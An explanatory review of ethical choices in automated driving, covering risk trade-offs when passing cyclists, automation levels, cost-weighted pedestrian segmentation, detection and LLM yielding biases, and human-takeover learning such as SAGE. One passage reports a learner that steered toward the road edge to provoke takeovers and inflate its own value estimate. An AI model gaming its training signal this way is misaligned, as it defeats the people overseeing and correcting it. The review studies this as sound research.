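# Ethical decisions in automated vehicles and the part people play in training and in real time

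## How an automated vehicle decides, and where people come in

In an automated vehicle, software steers, brakes and accelerates, at least under set conditions. Some are private cars whose owners must watch the road, and others are taxis with no one in the driver's seat. Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, reports that Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had opened its driverless service in 14 cities by September 2026. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, uses data from the state regulator to put the company's driverless rides in California that month at 1,528,823.

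Driving decisions affect how risk is divided among road users. A driver who hurries through a left turn saves the passengers a few seconds but makes anyone crossing the side street slightly less safe. Automated driving software makes similar trade-offs, shaped by the people who labelled the images it learned from and chose what its training rewarded. Some people still sit behind the wheel, ready to brake. Engineers say a system has a human in the loop when a person's input is part of how it learns or acts.

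Much of the public argument has been about collision dilemmas, imagined cases in which a crash is certain and the vehicle can choose only whom it harms. Li and Okhrin (2025) argue in *Learning to Drive Ethically* that these rare cases draw attention away from everyday decisions, such as how closely to follow another vehicle and when to yield, which together determine how safe a city street is.

### Passing a cyclist

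A car behind a cyclist on a two-lane road with oncoming traffic can pass close to the cyclist, swing wide towards the oncoming traffic, or stay behind. Human drivers often pass too close. *A Geometry-Informed Computer Vision Method for Detecting and Examining Overtaking Vehicles* (2026) reports passing gaps measured from a bicycle, with an average of 169 cm and a minimum of 88 cm. A third of the passes were closer than 5 feet (152.4 cm), the legal minimum in several US jurisdictions.

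Software gets to its choice through perception, prediction, planning and control.

Perception turns sensor signals into a description of the road. LaCroix (2022), in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, lists the usual equipment: video cameras, radar, lidar (which measures distance with laser light) and ultrasonic sensors for kerbs and nearby vehicles. Neural networks process the signals as they arrive and give each object a label and a position. Here they might detect a bicycle fifteen metres ahead near the right-hand edge and a line of cars approaching on the left.

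The vehicle predicts where each of these will be over the next few seconds. The cyclist may swerve round a pothole, so a useful prediction gives a range of likely positions. Li and Okhrin use a bell-shaped distribution around the expected position at each instant to calculate how likely a collision is.

The planning software compares the paths the car could take. Li and Okhrin define the risk to each person as the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do. Harm rises along an S-shaped curve with the change in speed of the person's vehicle. Each side's change in speed is the closing speed multiplied by the other side's mass and divided by their combined mass, so the lighter side's speed changes more.

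Suppose a car weighing 1,800 kg and travelling at 12 metres per second (43 km/h) comes up behind a cyclist who weighs 90 kg with the bicycle and is travelling at 5 metres per second. If they collide, the cyclist's speed changes by about 6.7 metres per second and the car's by 0.3. If the car instead pulls out too far and hits an oncoming car of the same weight and speed head-on, each car's speed changes by 12 metres per second. Every ten centimetres the car moves to the left therefore lowers the chance of a crash that would hurt almost nobody but the cyclist, and raises the chance of one that would hurt people in both cars, including its own passengers. Staying behind the cyclist lowers both risks but causes delay.

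That is a risk distribution, the way the chance and severity of harm are divided among passengers and other road users. A planner produces one even if nobody intended it and the code doesn't mention ethics, because the gap it picks determines each person's share of the risk. *DriveFoundry* (2026), a paper on data and models for automated driving, includes a similar scene, with parked vehicles in place of the cyclist and a white car oncoming. The accompanying advice is to shift slightly away from the parked vehicles while enough clearance remains, and otherwise to slow down and wait. Whether the vehicle shifts or waits depends on how much clearance counts as "enough", so the system must contain a number for it somewhere.

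Control then turns the chosen path into steering and speed changes, correcting small errors as the car moves. The whole cycle repeats many times before the car has passed the bicycle. LaCroix notes that some developers train a single network to do all four tasks instead of using a separate component for each.

Li and Okhrin tested this situation in simulation, using traffic recorded on American streets. They used reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error from rewards, to train several versions of a policy, the function that turns what the vehicle observes into an action. One version was rewarded for speed, progress and arrival and penalized for crashes. Behind the cyclist, it moved sideways and immediately tried to overtake, leaving an uncomfortably small gap. Another version had the same rewards plus a limit on the expected risk to everyone on the road, and it stayed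 behind the cyclist. Across 75 scenes not used in training, the average risk to other people was 0.398 for the plain version and 0.071 for the risk-limited version under its strictest limit. The risk to the car's occupants also fell, from 0.082 to 0.029.

Two simplified versions, trained with the same risk cost but each missing one part of the learning method, also attempted the risky overtaking. The software had to learn from rare dangerous moments as well as have risk included in its objective. The test was also easier than driving on a street. Li and Okhrin assumed reliable perception, and for cyclists they calculated risk from the path each cyclist actually took, with some noise added, whereas a car on the road would have to predict that path. Their formula also has a gap that matters for overtaking. It gives a collision probability above zero only if the expected outlines of the car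 and bicycle overlap, so an expected narrow miss scores the same as a pass that leaves plenty of room.

### Who must be watching

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5. The levels matter here only because they determine who has to watch the road. *Levels of Automation*, a chart from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), shows who that is at each level. Up to Level 2, the human drives and monitors the road, even when the system controls both steering and speed. At Level 3, the system drives, but a person must be available to take over on request. At Level 4, nobody on board has to watch the road as long as the vehicle stays within its service area, and Level 5 removes that limit.

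A vehicle's automation level reflects what the driver must do as well as what the car can do. DeMattia's *Mercedes Is Bringing Hands-Free Driving To Certain U.S. Highways In 2027* describes a Mercedes system that can drive through a city from starting point to destination. Mercedes classes it as Level 2, so the driver must pay attention and keep their hands on the wheel throughout. The driver is expected to intervene if, for example, the car is about to pass too close to a cyclist. According to NHTSA, every vehicle on sale in the United States needs the driver's full attention.

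Level 3 is awkward because people may stop driving but must start again when the system requests it. A mandatory Chinese standard, due to take effect in July 2027, will require Level 3 systems to monitor whether the driver is able to take over (蔺, 2026, *L3级自动驾驶系统须配驾驶人接管监测*). Waymo's taxis fit Level 4 and carry no driver, though people may still help remotely. SAE International's *SAE Revises Levels of Driving Automation* (2021) reports that the latest revision added terms for such remote support.

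The levels describe expected roles. Under SAE International's *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a driver who stops watching the road while using adaptive cruise control still has the role of driver but is neglecting it. The level applies to the feature engaged at the time, so a car can change level during a trip. An investigator who knows the level at a given moment can therefore tell who should have been watching, but not whether anyone was.

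### Self-recognition and scene recognition

A good human driver reads the road and notices when it is getting too difficult. *Human-In-The-Loop Machine Learning for Safe and Ethical Autonomous Vehicles* (Emami, Almeida and colleagues, 2024), a survey of ways to bring people into machine learning for vehicles, calls the machine counterparts of these abilities scene recognition and self-recognition. Scene recognition means reading the surroundings accurately, including people, obstacles and whatever is changing. Self-recognition means that the system can understand its own condition, its limits and its role in the current situation. "Understand" is a loose word here, since engineers can build a system that estimates these things, and the definition doesn't require the vehicle to be conscious.

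When an automated vehicle is behind a cyclist, scene recognition identifies the bicycle, the oncoming cars and the space between them. Self-recognition would register that low sun has shortened the cameras' range and that nobody on board is ready to take the wheel.

Emami and colleagues cite Chen's *Ethical Governance of AI* (2023) for these terms, but that short conference paper from a philosophy department uses both without defining them this way. In the procedure Chen proposes, "scene recognition" is a step in which researchers put a decision to the public in an online questionnaire. The definitions are best treated as Emami and colleagues' own.

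Emami and colleagues argue that people can improve either ability because they grasp local habits and norms that training data miss. In their example, pedestrians cross a road wherever they like, and software trained elsewhere might stop abruptly or fail to yield. If the software can detect that it is in difficulty and request help, an operator who knows the place can override it and adjust the rewards so that it gives pedestrians priority from then on. They also emphasize active learning, in which a model selects the examples it is least certain about, a person labels them, and the model trains again on the enlarged set. Each label improves scene recognition, while selecting the examples requires a measure of the model's own uncertainty, which is a rudimentary form of self-recognition.

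This is a proposal. Emami and colleagues ran no experiment to test whether human input improves either kind of recognition, or whether better recognition makes driving more ethical. The studies they review report results such as shorter training, better obstacle avoidance and fewer false alarms, and many concern drones. The argument is still plausible for scene recognition, because corrected labels can be used directly to train the model. It is weaker for self-recognition, because a model can learn from many corrections and remain overconfident about the next odd case. Emami and colleagues also note that annotators get tired and distracted, and that human feedback slows training and can introduce bias.

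### When a person can decide

People first come in at the labelling stage. Long before any car meets the cyclist, annotators mark the bicycles in recorded images. This work limits what the vehicle can later take into account. LaCroix warns that if the training examples always include crosswalks, a system may come to rely on the crosswalk instead of the pedestrian.

During training, people decide what counts as good driving. Emami and colleagues describe trainers who add rewards of their own, who replace a dangerous action with a safer one while the software practises, or who pick the better of two recorded drives, a method known as preference learning. Engineers also write the basic rewards. In Li and Okhrin's simulation, for example, the software earned 25 points for reaching the destination. It lost 10 for hitting another vehicle and 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist, or for leaving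 the road. These figures affect what the software learns, though Li and Okhrin do not present them as a measure of what a cyclist's life is worth.

Setting rules overlaps with training, but legislators or regulators may do it as well as engineers. Examples include a minimum passing distance, the cap on risk that Li and Okhrin set at three different values in their experiment, and the Chinese standard's requirement, as 蔺 reports it, that an automated system be at least as safe as a competent and attentive driver.

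Once the car is on the road, the owner supervises the software at Level 2, and a safety driver does so in a test vehicle. Both watch the software and take over when it fails, with perhaps a second or two to see that the gap is too small. If nobody is at the wheel, the vehicle may send a request to remote assistance, where a person answers it while the software keeps driving.

Finally, engineers or investigators review the recordings and judge whether the pass was acceptable. They may then change the labels, rewards or rules used to train later vehicles.

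People's decisions at these moments affect very different numbers of cars. Stumpf's *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* reports that Waymo runs roughly 4,000 cars. A passing margin written into their shared software would apply to all of them, on roads its author has never seen. A safety driver who brakes affects only one car, and can see the actual cyclist but has almost no time to think.

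### Outcomes and duties

People who make these decisions need some idea of what makes a choice right, and most of the terms for discussing this come from two families of ethical theory. Outcome-based ethics, best known in the form of utilitarianism, judges an action by its consequences. The right action is the one that does the most good or the least harm overall. In the cyclist example, that means choosing the path with the lowest expected harm, counting everyone's risk and perhaps everyone's lost time. If lost time counts, someone has to decide how many minutes of delay are as bad as a small chance of a broken leg.

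Duty-based ethics, or deontology, holds that some actions are required or forbidden by principle, whatever the consequences. One example is a rule never to pass a cyclist with less than five feet to spare, however much time passing would save. If the road is too narrow for the car to leave five feet without crossing a line it may not cross, the car waits. The difficulty falls on the people who write the rules, who must foresee roads where two rules conflict.

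Working systems tend to combine duties with calculation, and the mixture can be misleading. Li and Okhrin's risk-limited policy maximizes reward under a cap on expected total risk over time. The cap resembles a duty, but a vehicle could pass a cyclist dangerously close once and still stay under it if the rest of the driving is low-risk. The five-foot rule, by contrast, applies to every pass.

Several people may thus have contributed to a pass at 90 cm, among them an annotator, an engineer who chose a penalty and an owner who was looking at a phone. Working out each person's part requires asking who decided and when, what information they had, and who answered for the result. Timing matters because a choice made in an office two years earlier calls for a different remedy from one made in the last second. The engineer, unlike the owner, had no information about this road. The person who answers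 for the result may not be the one who decided it, so the owner can end up accounting for a gap that the engineer's penalty produced.

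## Scene recognition: the cost of mistaking a person for the road

A planner can leave room only for people the perception software has found. The software often finds them by semantic segmentation, which assigns every pixel of a camera image to a class such as road, building or person. If it assigns a pedestrian's pixels to the road, the car may drive on unless another sensor detects the person. In 2018, a test car in Tempe, Arizona, misclassified a pedestrian before hitting and killing her. Researchers at the University of Wuppertal and Volkswagen have studied the last step of segmentation, where the software uses probabilities to choose a class for each pixel. This step requires a judgement about which mistakes matter most.

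### From labels to probabilities

Segmentation software learns from street scenes that people have coloured in by hand. A widely used collection, Cityscapes, comes from a vehicle that drove through European cities. According to *Exploring Spatial Diversity for Region-based Active Learning* (2025), it has 2,975 images for training, 500 for validation and 1,525 for testing, each with about two million pixels and 19 possible classes. *Do Instance Priors Help Weakly Supervised Semantic Segmentation?* (2026) reports that finely labelling 100 images takes 150 hours, or 4,463 hours for the training set. Scribbling across each object instead takes 109 hours, and software trained on the scribbles with the paper's proposed method performs about as well.

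A neural network predicts a class for each pixel, and the training procedure then adjusts the network to give the annotator's label a higher probability next time. Given a new image, the trained network assigns each pixel a probability for every class on the annotators' list, and only for those classes. Cityscapes has classes for "person" and "rider" but none for children, so software trained on it cannot treat a child differently from an adult.

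### Which error is worse

Suppose the network gives a pixel a 10% chance of being part of a person and a 90% chance of being road. Labeling it road risks running someone over, while labeling it a person risks braking unnecessarily. Choosing between the labels also requires judging how bad each mistake would be, which the percentages don't measure.

Chan, Rottmann and colleagues (2019), in *The Ethical Dilemma when (not) Setting up Cost-based Decision Rules*, set out a general rule. Someone first assigns a cost to every possible confusion. The software then works out the expected cost of each class it could choose, and picks the class with the lowest:

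expected cost of choosing class k = sum over all classes y of c(k, y) × p(y)

Here p(y) is the probability that the true class is y, and c(k, y) is the cost of choosing class k when the true class is y. A correct choice has a cost of zero.

Suppose the network gives a pixel a 0.1 probability of being a person and a 0.9 probability of being road. If either error has an invented cost of 1, labelling the pixel road has an expected cost of 0.1 and labelling it a person 0.9, so the software labels it road. If missing a person costs 20 and a false alarm still costs 1, the expected costs are 20 × 0.1 = 2 for road and 1 × 0.9 = 0.9 for person. The software now labels the pixel a person, although neither the image nor the network has changed.

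The decision switches where the two expected costs are equal. If p is the chance that a pixel shows a person, that happens when 20p = 1 − p, so p = 1/21, or just under 5%. The system labels any pixel above that threshold as a person. Only the ratio of the two costs matters, so costs of 2,000 and 100 would give the same result.

Most segmentation software skips this calculation and picks the most probable class. Chan and colleagues prove that this amounts to giving every confusion the same cost. If every confusion costs 1, the expected cost of choosing a class is the probability that it is wrong, which is lowest for the most probable class. A developer who uses this rule without considering costs therefore treats mistaking a pedestrian for the road as just as bad as mistaking a building for a tree.

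One alternative is to give more weight to missing classes that are rare in the training images. *Application of Decision Rules for Handling Class Imbalance in Semantic Segmentation* (2019) compares this with the usual rule. The two give the same result for most pixels, where the network is confident. Elsewhere the alternative favours the rarer class, so larger areas are marked as people. *MetaFusion* (2019) describes a drawback, which is that the software overlooks fewer rare objects but reports more that aren't there. Rarity is also a poor measure of how much harm a mistake could do, since traffic signs are rare too.

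A strict duty never to mistake a person for anything else would work worse. It gives that mistake an infinite cost, which lowers the switching point to zero. Because these networks give every class a nonzero probability, the software would classify everything as a person and the car could not set off.

### What changing the costs did

Chan and colleagues ran one trained network on the 500 Cityscapes validation images with three sets of costs. The first set gave every mistake the same cost. In the second, which they called altruistic, mistaking a person for road cost 1,000 and the reverse cost 1. The third, which they called egoistic, put the car's occupants first, so mistaking a building or wall for road cost 1,000 and mistaking a person for road cost only 10. The table gives the results for people in the street area of the image. Recall is the share of true person pixels that the software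 found, and precision is the share of the pixels it marked as a person that were correct.

| Costs | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | 99.81% | 41.12% |
| Equal | 94.98% | 89.87% |
| Egoistic | 70.07% | 93.88% |

The altruistic costs cut the share of missed person pixels from about 5% to 0.2%, but almost six in ten of the pixels marked as a person were something else. A car that reacted to all of them would keep braking when no one was there, which would annoy its passengers and endanger them if the driver behind was too close. With the egoistic costs, the system missed 30% of person pixels in the street and 45% on the sidewalk.

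These figures are for pixels, not pedestrians. With equal costs, most of what the network missed was small parts of people standing behind cars or round corners, so 5% does not mean one pedestrian in twenty. No car used the results to drive, and a real car would have other sensors and a planner that might compensate for some errors. Chan and colleagues, whose work Volkswagen partly funded, chose the two unequal sets of costs ad hoc to show that the choice of costs matters, and did not recommend any of the three sets.

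### Asking the public for the numbers

Chan, Dardashti and colleagues (2023), in *What should AI see?*, surveyed the public about errors in scene recognition. Between June 2019 and November 2020, 520 people gave 5,045 judgements online. They viewed street scenes with one object highlighted and rated how serious it would be if the software mistook that object for something else. The scale ran from 1, as bad as confusing a car with a bus, to a million. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to answer as a passenger or as someone outside the car.

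They then applied the average costs to a segmentation network and counted the people it overlooked within 46.5 metres, their assumed braking distance at 50 km/h. A person counted as detected if the network found more than half of their pixels. It overlooked 745 people with equal costs and 534 with the passenger group's costs. Precision for people fell by only about three points, from 88.18% to 85.01%. The earlier experiment used a different network, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but a moderate tilt towards caution seems to cause far less needless braking than an extreme one. The gain was smaller close to the car. Of 817 people within 20.6 metres, the braking distance at 30 km/h, the network overlooked 90 with equal costs and 77 with the passenger group's costs.

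Participants answering as outsiders rated mistaking a person for road as about 324,000 times as bad as the car-and-bus error, against 55,000 for the passenger group. Yet the software overlooked 607 people when it used the outsiders' ratings, more than with the passenger group's. The outsiders had also given false alarms high ratings, and the software's choices depend only on the ratios between ratings. Their average ratings were about 3,200 for mistaking a vehicle or bicycle for a person and about 1,400 for the reverse. With those ratings, the software would label a pixel that could be either as a person only if it was at least about 70% likely to be one.

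More than half of the participants who gave their age were between 19 and 24, and some complained that the task was too complicated for non-experts. The survey is good evidence that people reject equal costs, but it gives only weak support for any particular set of cost values because participants could not see what effect their answers would have.

### Choosing what people label

Costs only help if the network's probabilities are reasonable. If it gives a person in an unusual pose a one-in-a-thousand chance of being a person, a cost of 20 won't be enough to make it classify them as one. The usual remedy is more labelled examples, but labelling an image in fine detail takes an hour and a half, so nobody can do it for everything a fleet of cars records.

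In active learning, people label the examples a model is least sure of, which aims to use their time where it helps most. Those examples can be much smaller than a whole image. *Diffusion-Driven Two-Stage Active Learning for Low-Budget Semantic Segmentation* (2025) uses an average of one labelled pixel per image in total over ten rounds, or about 300 pixels a round for Cityscapes.

In a recent variant, another model generates the first labels and people correct a selection of them. *A²LC* (2025) reports that, on Cityscapes, this method beat an earlier label-correction method with only 20% of the earlier method's budget, and performed 27.23% better with the same budget.

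Selecting images by uncertainty does save labelling work, but it misses mistakes the network makes confidently. If the network confidently takes a crouching child for a bollard, the image ranks low and no annotator sees it. A vehicle that uses a similar measure to estimate its own limits on the road has the same problem. Selection based only on uncertainty can also reintroduce the assumption that all errors are equally serious, because doubt between a wall and a fence then gets as much human attention as doubt between a person and the road.

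Other researchers want to train detectors without human labels. In *When the City Teaches the Car* (2026), roadside sensor units send passing cars the positions of the objects they have detected, and each car's detector learns from these. This saves labour, but any kind of pedestrian that the roadside units tend to miss would also be missing from the car's training labels.

### Whom the software misses

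Applying the same penalty for every missed person protects everyone equally only if the software recognises everyone equally well. In *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection*, Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern (2019) found that detectors were consistently less precise for pedestrians with darker skin, by 4 to 10%. They also warned that their validation images contained only 387 lighter-skinned and 100 darker-skinned people large enough to classify. Confirming a five-point gap would take about 12,000 lighter-skinned and 4,000 darker-skinned people.

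A larger study brought the claim wide publicity, but its revised version no longer supports the part about skin tone. King's College London's *Driverless cars worse at detecting children and darker skinned pedestrians say scientists* announced that detection was almost 20% more accurate for adults than for children and just over 7.5% more accurate for light-skinned than for dark-skinned people. The Argument's *No, Waymos aren't racist* traces a later claim about automated vehicles and people of colour to the 2023 preprint behind that announcement. The revised version, *Bias Behind the Wheel* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023), reports that eight research detectors missed an average of 30.15% of light-skinned and 29.71% of dark-skinned pedestrians, a difference that is not statistically significant. Three of the eight did show a significant gap, and all three missed light-skinned people more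 often.

All eight detectors missed children more often than adults, with average miss rates of 43.89% and 23.75%. Even Cascade RCNN, one of the two most accurate, missed 26.57% of children and 5.12% of adults. Li and colleagues suggest that this is partly because children fill fewer pixels. At night the average miss rate for children rose to 63.20%, and a gap appeared between women (36.57%) and men (33.20%). The images included only 591 children, but the age gap was consistent across four collections of images.

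Newer tests have looked beyond demographic groups. In *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) ran eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians in 31 European cities. The detectors missed people more often when they stood with legs parallel or appeared side-on, as someone crossing in front of a car usually does. A hidden lower body reduced detection more than a hidden head. The size of these gaps depends on how confident the software must be before it reports a person. As the confidence required of Cascade R-CNN rose from 0 to 75%, the gap in miss rate between people with a hidden knee and those with a visible one grew from 1.6 to 12.6 percentage points. A developer who raises the required confidence to avoid needless braking therefore puts most of the added risk on people who are already hard to see.

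Even after detecting pedestrians, the software may treat them unequally. Some researchers now use general-purpose language models, including ones that accept images, to guide driving decisions. In *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding*, Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave such models 3,157 written street scenes and varied only the description of the pedestrian. Qwen-3, a small open model, chose to stop for 92% of pedestrians with no stated gender, 61% of women and 10% of people described as paralysed. Llama-3.1 chose to stop for at least 95% of pedestrians in every disability group, and GPT-4o showed only small differences.

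Yoldas and colleagues also tested models on photographs, with mixed results. Qwen-2.5-VL chose to stop for 7% of people it classed as "fair white" and for none it classed as dark-skinned, while Qwen-3-VL stopped more often for women than for men. This test is weaker because the model itself estimated each person's traits and the scenes differed in other ways. Both tests used static scenes, and neither involved a car in service. They still show that bias can enter after a person has been detected, where checking miss rates would not reveal it. Training on footage of human drivers can also introduce bias. In UT Austin's *Unyielding Bias*, Bhat warns that a car trained on the team's recordings would yield less to men, to people with darker skin and to people who look unhoused.

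### Who sets the costs, and who can see them

If nobody sets the costs of the two errors, the usual decision rule treats them as equal. When someone does set them, the decision seems to be made between companies. Kognic's *Navigating some ethical dilemmas of increasingly automated driving*, a labelling company's account of its own practice, says customers frequently ask whether a missed object or a false alarm is worse. On a street with both people and mannequins, for example, one might prefer annotators to label a mannequin as a pedestrian rather than a pedestrian as a mannequin. Kognic says it helps clients settle such trade-offs according to the vehicle's function, its level of automation, the context and the type of object. The preference goes into the labelling instructions, and the network learns the resulting labels as fact, so someone who later inspected the decision rule would not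 find the preference there.

In GovTech's *Are driverless cars less effective at spotting kids and people of color?*, Jie Zhang, who worked on the study of children and skin tone, says manufacturers do not release details of their pedestrian-detection software. Zhang is "quite sure" that this software has the same biases, because manufacturers usually build on the same open-source systems. That is an inference, and a car that combines cameras with lidar and radar may do much better than a research detector working from single images.

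The New Republic's *Waymos Aren't Going to Solve Traffic Deaths* cites Waymo's figure that its cars have 92% fewer crashes that injure pedestrians than average human drivers in the same places. If that is right, Waymo's perception system works well overall. But the figure covers all pedestrians, so it cannot show whether children benefit as much as adults, and it reflects braking and route choice as well as perception. To check how a company weighs failing to detect a child against stopping needlessly, a regulator would need its labelling instructions, its decision thresholds and its miss rates by age.

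## The SAGE system: a vehicle that estimates its limits and hands over control

Annotators and engineers make their choices before a drive begins, and eventually a car meets a scene that none of them foresaw. Ideally, the software would then estimate that it cannot handle the scene and pass control to someone, or something, more competent. SAGE (self-aware guided exploration) is the most concrete recent attempt to build such software. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe the system in *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* and test it in three driving simulations and on an indoor robot vehicle.

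SAGE computes two numbers, which Hu and colleagues call fear and curiosity. Fear estimates how likely things are to go wrong in the next few moments, and curiosity measures how far the software's prediction was from what just happened. When fear is too high, an expert takes over, which may be a person, a rule-based controller or another trained policy. The software later trains on what the expert did. Hu and colleagues use "self-awareness" to mean only these estimates, so SAGE is a working example of the self-recognition that Emami and colleagues proposed but did not test.

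### Earlier systems

A vehicle can detect that something is abnormal only if it has a model of what is normal. Ravanbakhsh, Baydoun and colleagues (2018) built such a model in *Learning Multi-Modal Self-Awareness Models for Autonomous Vehicles from Human Driving*. An operator drove a research vehicle round a building, and the software learned to predict the vehicle's movement and what its camera would show. Large prediction errors marked a situation as unfamiliar. In later tests, the errors rose when the operator made a U-turn to avoid a pedestrian and when the operator stopped to let people cross. In the U-turn test, however, the camera's prediction error barely changed when the pedestrian first came into view, because the error was averaged over the whole image and a small figure makes little difference to that average.

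In *Learning Self-Awareness for Autonomous Vehicles*, Ravanbakhsh, Baydoun and colleagues (2020) describe the goal as a "sense of the limit" that would let a vehicle call in a human operator in time. Their experiments tested detecting unfamiliar situations but not calling the operator.

Another approach gives the vehicle explicit models of its own shape, dynamics and current capabilities. *Supporting Safe Decision Making Through Holistic System-Level Representations & Monitoring* (Nolte, Jatzkowski and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a vehicle that cannot see enough of the road behind it and therefore rules out changing lanes. Unlike a prediction error, such a model identifies the cause of a limit, but engineers have to anticipate each kind of limit to model it.

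Meanwhile, other researchers were studying how a car can learn from a person who takes over. The simplest way to learn from a driver is to copy recorded actions, but small mistakes then take the car into positions the driver was never in, where it has no example to follow. An older method, DAgger, lets the learner do some of the driving while an expert keeps supplying the correct action. At each instant, a weighted random choice decides whose action the car carries out. This is hard for a human expert because the car sometimes doesn't respond when they turn the wheel.

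*HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) instead lets the driver decide when to take and return control. When the driver sees danger, they take over and steer back to safety. The method adds only these recoveries to the training data. Kelly and colleagues also recorded how much the learner's neural networks disagreed at each takeover, which they called "doubt". They averaged the doubt over the last quarter of takeovers to get a threshold.

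In simulation, the trained policy had 0.6 collisions per kilometre when it started from positions below the threshold and 7.5 when it started from positions above it. The drivers' takeovers therefore gave a useful estimate of where the software was likely to fail, at least for the task tested, weaving between parked cars on a two-lane road. Kelly and colleagues also tried the method on a real car with simulated obstacles. It had no collisions and two rival methods had one each, but these numbers are too small to show a difference between the methods.

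Software that learns from a person's takeovers can also learn to exploit them. In Li, Peng and Zhou (2022), *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, the software received no score for driving well and had to infer what was good from a person's corrections. It also received a penalty at the start of each takeover, which increased with the difference between its action and the person's. Without this penalty, the software drove straight for the edge of the road, because making the person take over raised its estimate of how well it was doing. It then failed every test drive it made without the person.

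With the cost in place, the software completed 83% of drives in unfamiliar test scenes. Training took about 50 minutes, and the person drove for 8,316 of the 30,000 steps. The vehicle had about 30 collisions during training, compared with nearly 2,800 for a standard learner that took a million steps to reach a similar success rate without human help.

*HAIM-DRL* (Huang, Sheng and colleagues, 2024) added a penalty for disturbing the traffic behind. Its software completed 85% of its test drives, about the same as the copilot method, but its disturbance rate was 0.0023, compared with 0.038 for the copilot method. The penalty gave following drivers, who had no part in the training, some weight in what the software learned.

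A person using any of these three methods has to watch the whole time and judge when to step in. In SAGE, the software decides when a person should step in. *ThriftyDAgger* (2021) had already done this by combining novelty and risk, with a budget for human help.

### When SAGE hands over

SAGE starts with a world model, a group of neural networks that each use the current situation and a planned action to predict the next situation and a safety cost. In practice, the safety cost is the predicted probability of a violation, such as a collision or running a red light. Each network also gives a spread, which estimates how far off its predictions may be. SAGE averages the predictions and the spreads across the networks. It also runs the world model several steps ahead to detect dangers that take a moment to develop.

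Fear combines the two averages:

fear = β × predicted safety cost + (1 − β) × uncertainty

The uncertainty is the average spread, rescaled to be comparable with the cost. β, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much each part counts.

Curiosity is the distance between the situation the world model predicted and the one that followed. Some AI systems reward curiosity to encourage exploration. In SAGE it makes the system more cautious by lowering the level of fear at which the expert takes over:

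threshold = highest threshold − ρ × (highest threshold − lowest threshold)

Here ρ is curiosity rescaled using its recent average. If fear exceeds the threshold, the expert takes control and keeps it for a short period, so that a brief spike doesn't switch control back and forth.

Suppose β is 0.5, the predicted safety cost is 0.3 and the uncertainty is 0.7. Fear is then 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.5. Suppose the threshold can range from 0.3 to 0.7. On a familiar street where ρ is 0.25, the threshold is 0.7 − 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.6, so the software keeps driving. In an unfamiliar place where ρ is 0.75, the threshold is 0.4, so the expert takes over even though fear is still 0.5.

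Adding the two parts together also has a weakness. In this invented example, a predicted 90% chance of a crash with an uncertainty of only 0.1 gives a fear of 0.5 as well, so the software would keep driving on the familiar street despite predicting an almost certain crash. A higher β would prevent this but would make the system respond less to its own uncertainty. Whoever chooses β and the range of the threshold decides how much danger the software may handle alone and how often it will interrupt someone.

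### What the software learns from a takeover

During a takeover, SAGE records the expert's action and the action its own policy would have taken. Training later pulls the policy towards the expert's action, with a strength that depends on how much better that action seems:

weight = exp(value of the expert's action − value of the policy's own action)

Each value is the software's estimate of the total future reward after an action, reduced by expected fear. If the two actions have equal values, the weight is 1. The weight rises to about 2.7 if the expert's action has a value one point higher, and falls to about 0.37 if its value is one point lower.

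The aim is to learn most from corrections that matter and to avoid copying an expert's mistakes. But the learner judges the corrections. If an expert brakes for a reason that the learner's value estimates don't capture, the learner treats the correction as lost time and gives it little weight. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Human-in-the-Loop Deep Reinforcement Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving*, had used a similar weight that discounted human actions more heavily. It fell to zero when the human's action seemed no better than the software's, and it shrank as training went on.

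Fear also affects how the policy learns from its own driving. SAGE sets a target for average fear and raises the penalty on fear whenever the average exceeds it. Because the target applies to an average, it still allows an occasional reckless moment, as Li and Okhrin's cap does. SAGE is stricter about actual violations. It treats a violation as the end of the drive and assigns a penalty so large that, under Hu and colleagues' assumptions, any course leading to a violation scores below any course that stays safe. This works like a duty never to accept a crash to save time. However, every violation gets the same penalty, so the penalty does not distinguish between more and less serious crashes.

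### Four experiments with different experts

The first experiment tested how well a car that had learned one route could drive another. The first simulated route had junctions, a roundabout and a motorway merge, and the software controlled only the car's speed. After 1,000 practice drives, Hu and colleagues switched to a second route and added buses, fire engines, police cars and ambulances. Two learning algorithms without expert help then succeeded less often and had more collisions and red-light violations. SAGE's performance fell less and recovered sooner. As intended, its "fear" level and number of takeovers rose just after the switch and declined as training continued.

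The expert, however, was another trained policy, and for the second route Hu and colleagues used one that had already trained on that route. SAGE therefore had expert guidance that the methods it was compared with did not. A car arriving in a new city would not have such a policy, and if one existed, it would be simplest to use that policy to drive the car.

For the second experiment, Hu and colleagues used 500 short traffic scenes recorded by Waymo, 400 for training and 100 for testing. In the normal version of each scene, the surrounding vehicles moved as they had in the recording. In the adversarial version, the simulator changed their behaviour to make trouble more likely, for example by having a car cut in suddenly. The table shows results on the 100 test scenes, averaged over five training runs. FNI-RL is an earlier method that also learns a fear-like signal.

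| Method | Success, normal | Collisions, normal | Success, adversarial | Collisions, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard learner (SAC) | 71.0% | 21.2% | 46.8% | 43.8% |
| FNI-RL | 83.8% | 12.4% | 63.8% | 29.0% |
| SAGE | 88.4% | 8.8% | 79.6% | 13.2% |

On the adversarial scenes, SAGE had 70% fewer collisions than the standard learner while driving only about 5% slower. It also did much better than FNI-RL, so a fear-like signal alone does not explain the result. In the four adversarial scenes that Hu and colleagues show in detail, the fear-like signal jumped during training as another car closed in and the expert swerved or braked. After training, the software handled the same scenes without the expert.

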